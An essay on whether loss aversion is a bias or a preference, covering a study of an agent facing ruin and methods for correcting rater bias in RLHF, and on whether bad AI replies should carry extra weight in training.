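The best argument for calling loss aversion a mistake is that it makes people's choices depend on how someone describes the options. The woman would accept the toss she refused if she already thought of the $100 stake as gone, although her final wealth would be the same. She would also refuse a hundred tosses offered one at a time, although she would like the combined result. If she cares about her final wealth, at least some of these choices work against her. People also tend to expect losses to hurt more than they do.

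Loss aversion can be defended on the grounds that people care about how events feel as well as how much money they have. If losing $100 would upset the woman twice as much as winning $100 would please her, refusing the toss avoids a real harm. The description can matter for the same reason, because losing money she already thinks of as gone may hurt less. It also matters who decides, because if a system accepts a toss she would have refused and then loses, she has lost $100 on a bet she didn't want.

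Caution about losses can also be the best strategy for someone who cares only about total reward. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (Chen, 2026) studies a simulated agent that is permanently ruined if its points fall to zero. Each turn, the agent can take 1 point for certain or a gamble with a 65% chance of winning 24 points and a 35% chance of losing 30. The gamble earns 5.1 points on average, but the agent does best by taking the certain point until it has more than 30 points, when a single loss can no longer ruin it.

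When the agent is far from ruin, losing 30 points lowers its expected future reward about 2.23 times as much as winning 24 points raises it. For a win and a loss of the same size, Chen's formula gives a ratio of about 2.14. These ratios are similar to common estimates of λ but measure something different. The agent takes the gamble when it is that far from ruin, so an experimenter who watched its choices would not conclude that it was loss averse. Chen does not claim that the model explains human behaviour.

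The possibility of ruin is a good reason not to correct for every cautious choice. But it explains little of people's caution over small bets, since even the millionaires surveyed by Mrkva and colleagues were typically loss averse.

Part of a person's λ could be a mistake and part a preference. Suppose the woman chooses as if her λ were 2, but losses affect her only 1.3 times as strongly as gains. The $150/$100 toss is then worth 75 − 65 = 10 to her, and she would be better off accepting it. A system could explain this to her, describe the choice in both ways, and show her the likely result of a hundred tosses. If she still refuses, the case for respecting her answer is strong.

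### Correcting ratings of AI replies

In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) tried to correct for biased ratings during training. A language model estimated how likely each rater's choice between two answers was to reflect a bias. The higher the estimate, the less the choice counted in training the reward model.

They tested the method on questions designed to trigger about 30 biases, with simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. The starting model answered 42.4% of the questions correctly. Ordinary training on the biased ratings reduced this to about 2%, while training with the correction raised it to 67.6%. The correction helped more with biases that the judge recognised well. Compared with ordinary training, it raised accuracy by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases the judge identified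 best, but by no more than one point for the four it identified worst.

These questions had correct answers. For example, a woman can't be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Refusing a fair coin toss is not an error of this kind, so someone would have to decide that loss aversion is a mistake before a judge could flag it. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but argue that they reinterpret choices only where long-running research shows people are less rational. That defence is weaker for loss aversion, since researchers still disagree about how common it is.

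*BA-DPO* (2026), which adjusts preference training to reduce raters' biases, requires developers to state which features of a reply count as bias and which count as quality. Ratings can show how biases differ between raters, but not how much bias they all share. If every rater penalised errors twice as heavily, developers could not tell from the ratings alone whether the raters were biased or the errors were twice as harmful. The paper recommends involving the people affected in deciding what counts as bias.

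The case for giving bad replies more weight is strongest when the aim is to satisfy the model's users. Raters judge a reply after reading it, so they don't have to predict how it will feel. Equal weights also don't account for any extra annoyance that bad replies cause.

But weighting losses more heavily in each reply can produce a model that users would like less over time. Suppose a bold style of answering saves ten minutes 70% of the time and wastes ten minutes otherwise, while a cautious style always saves two. If wasted minutes count double, the bold style scores 7 − 6 = 1 on average and the cautious style 2, so training would favour the cautious one. But over a hundred questions, the bold style saves 400 minutes on average and the cautious style 200, and the bold style saves more about 98% of the time. Even a loss-averse user might prefer the bold style if she thought about the total.

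A single weight also applies to everyone, including loss-tolerant people. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that combining many people's comparisons does not produce a neutral human preference, because the result depends on whose judgements developers collect and how they combine them. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) says that training models to match human preferences may spread human biases.

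Equal weights are therefore a better default when the only reason to change them is a λ estimated from coin-toss bets. Developers could let people use each style for a few weeks and then ask which they want to keep. If most still chose the cautious style after seeing how much time each had saved, that would be good evidence for giving bad replies more weight.
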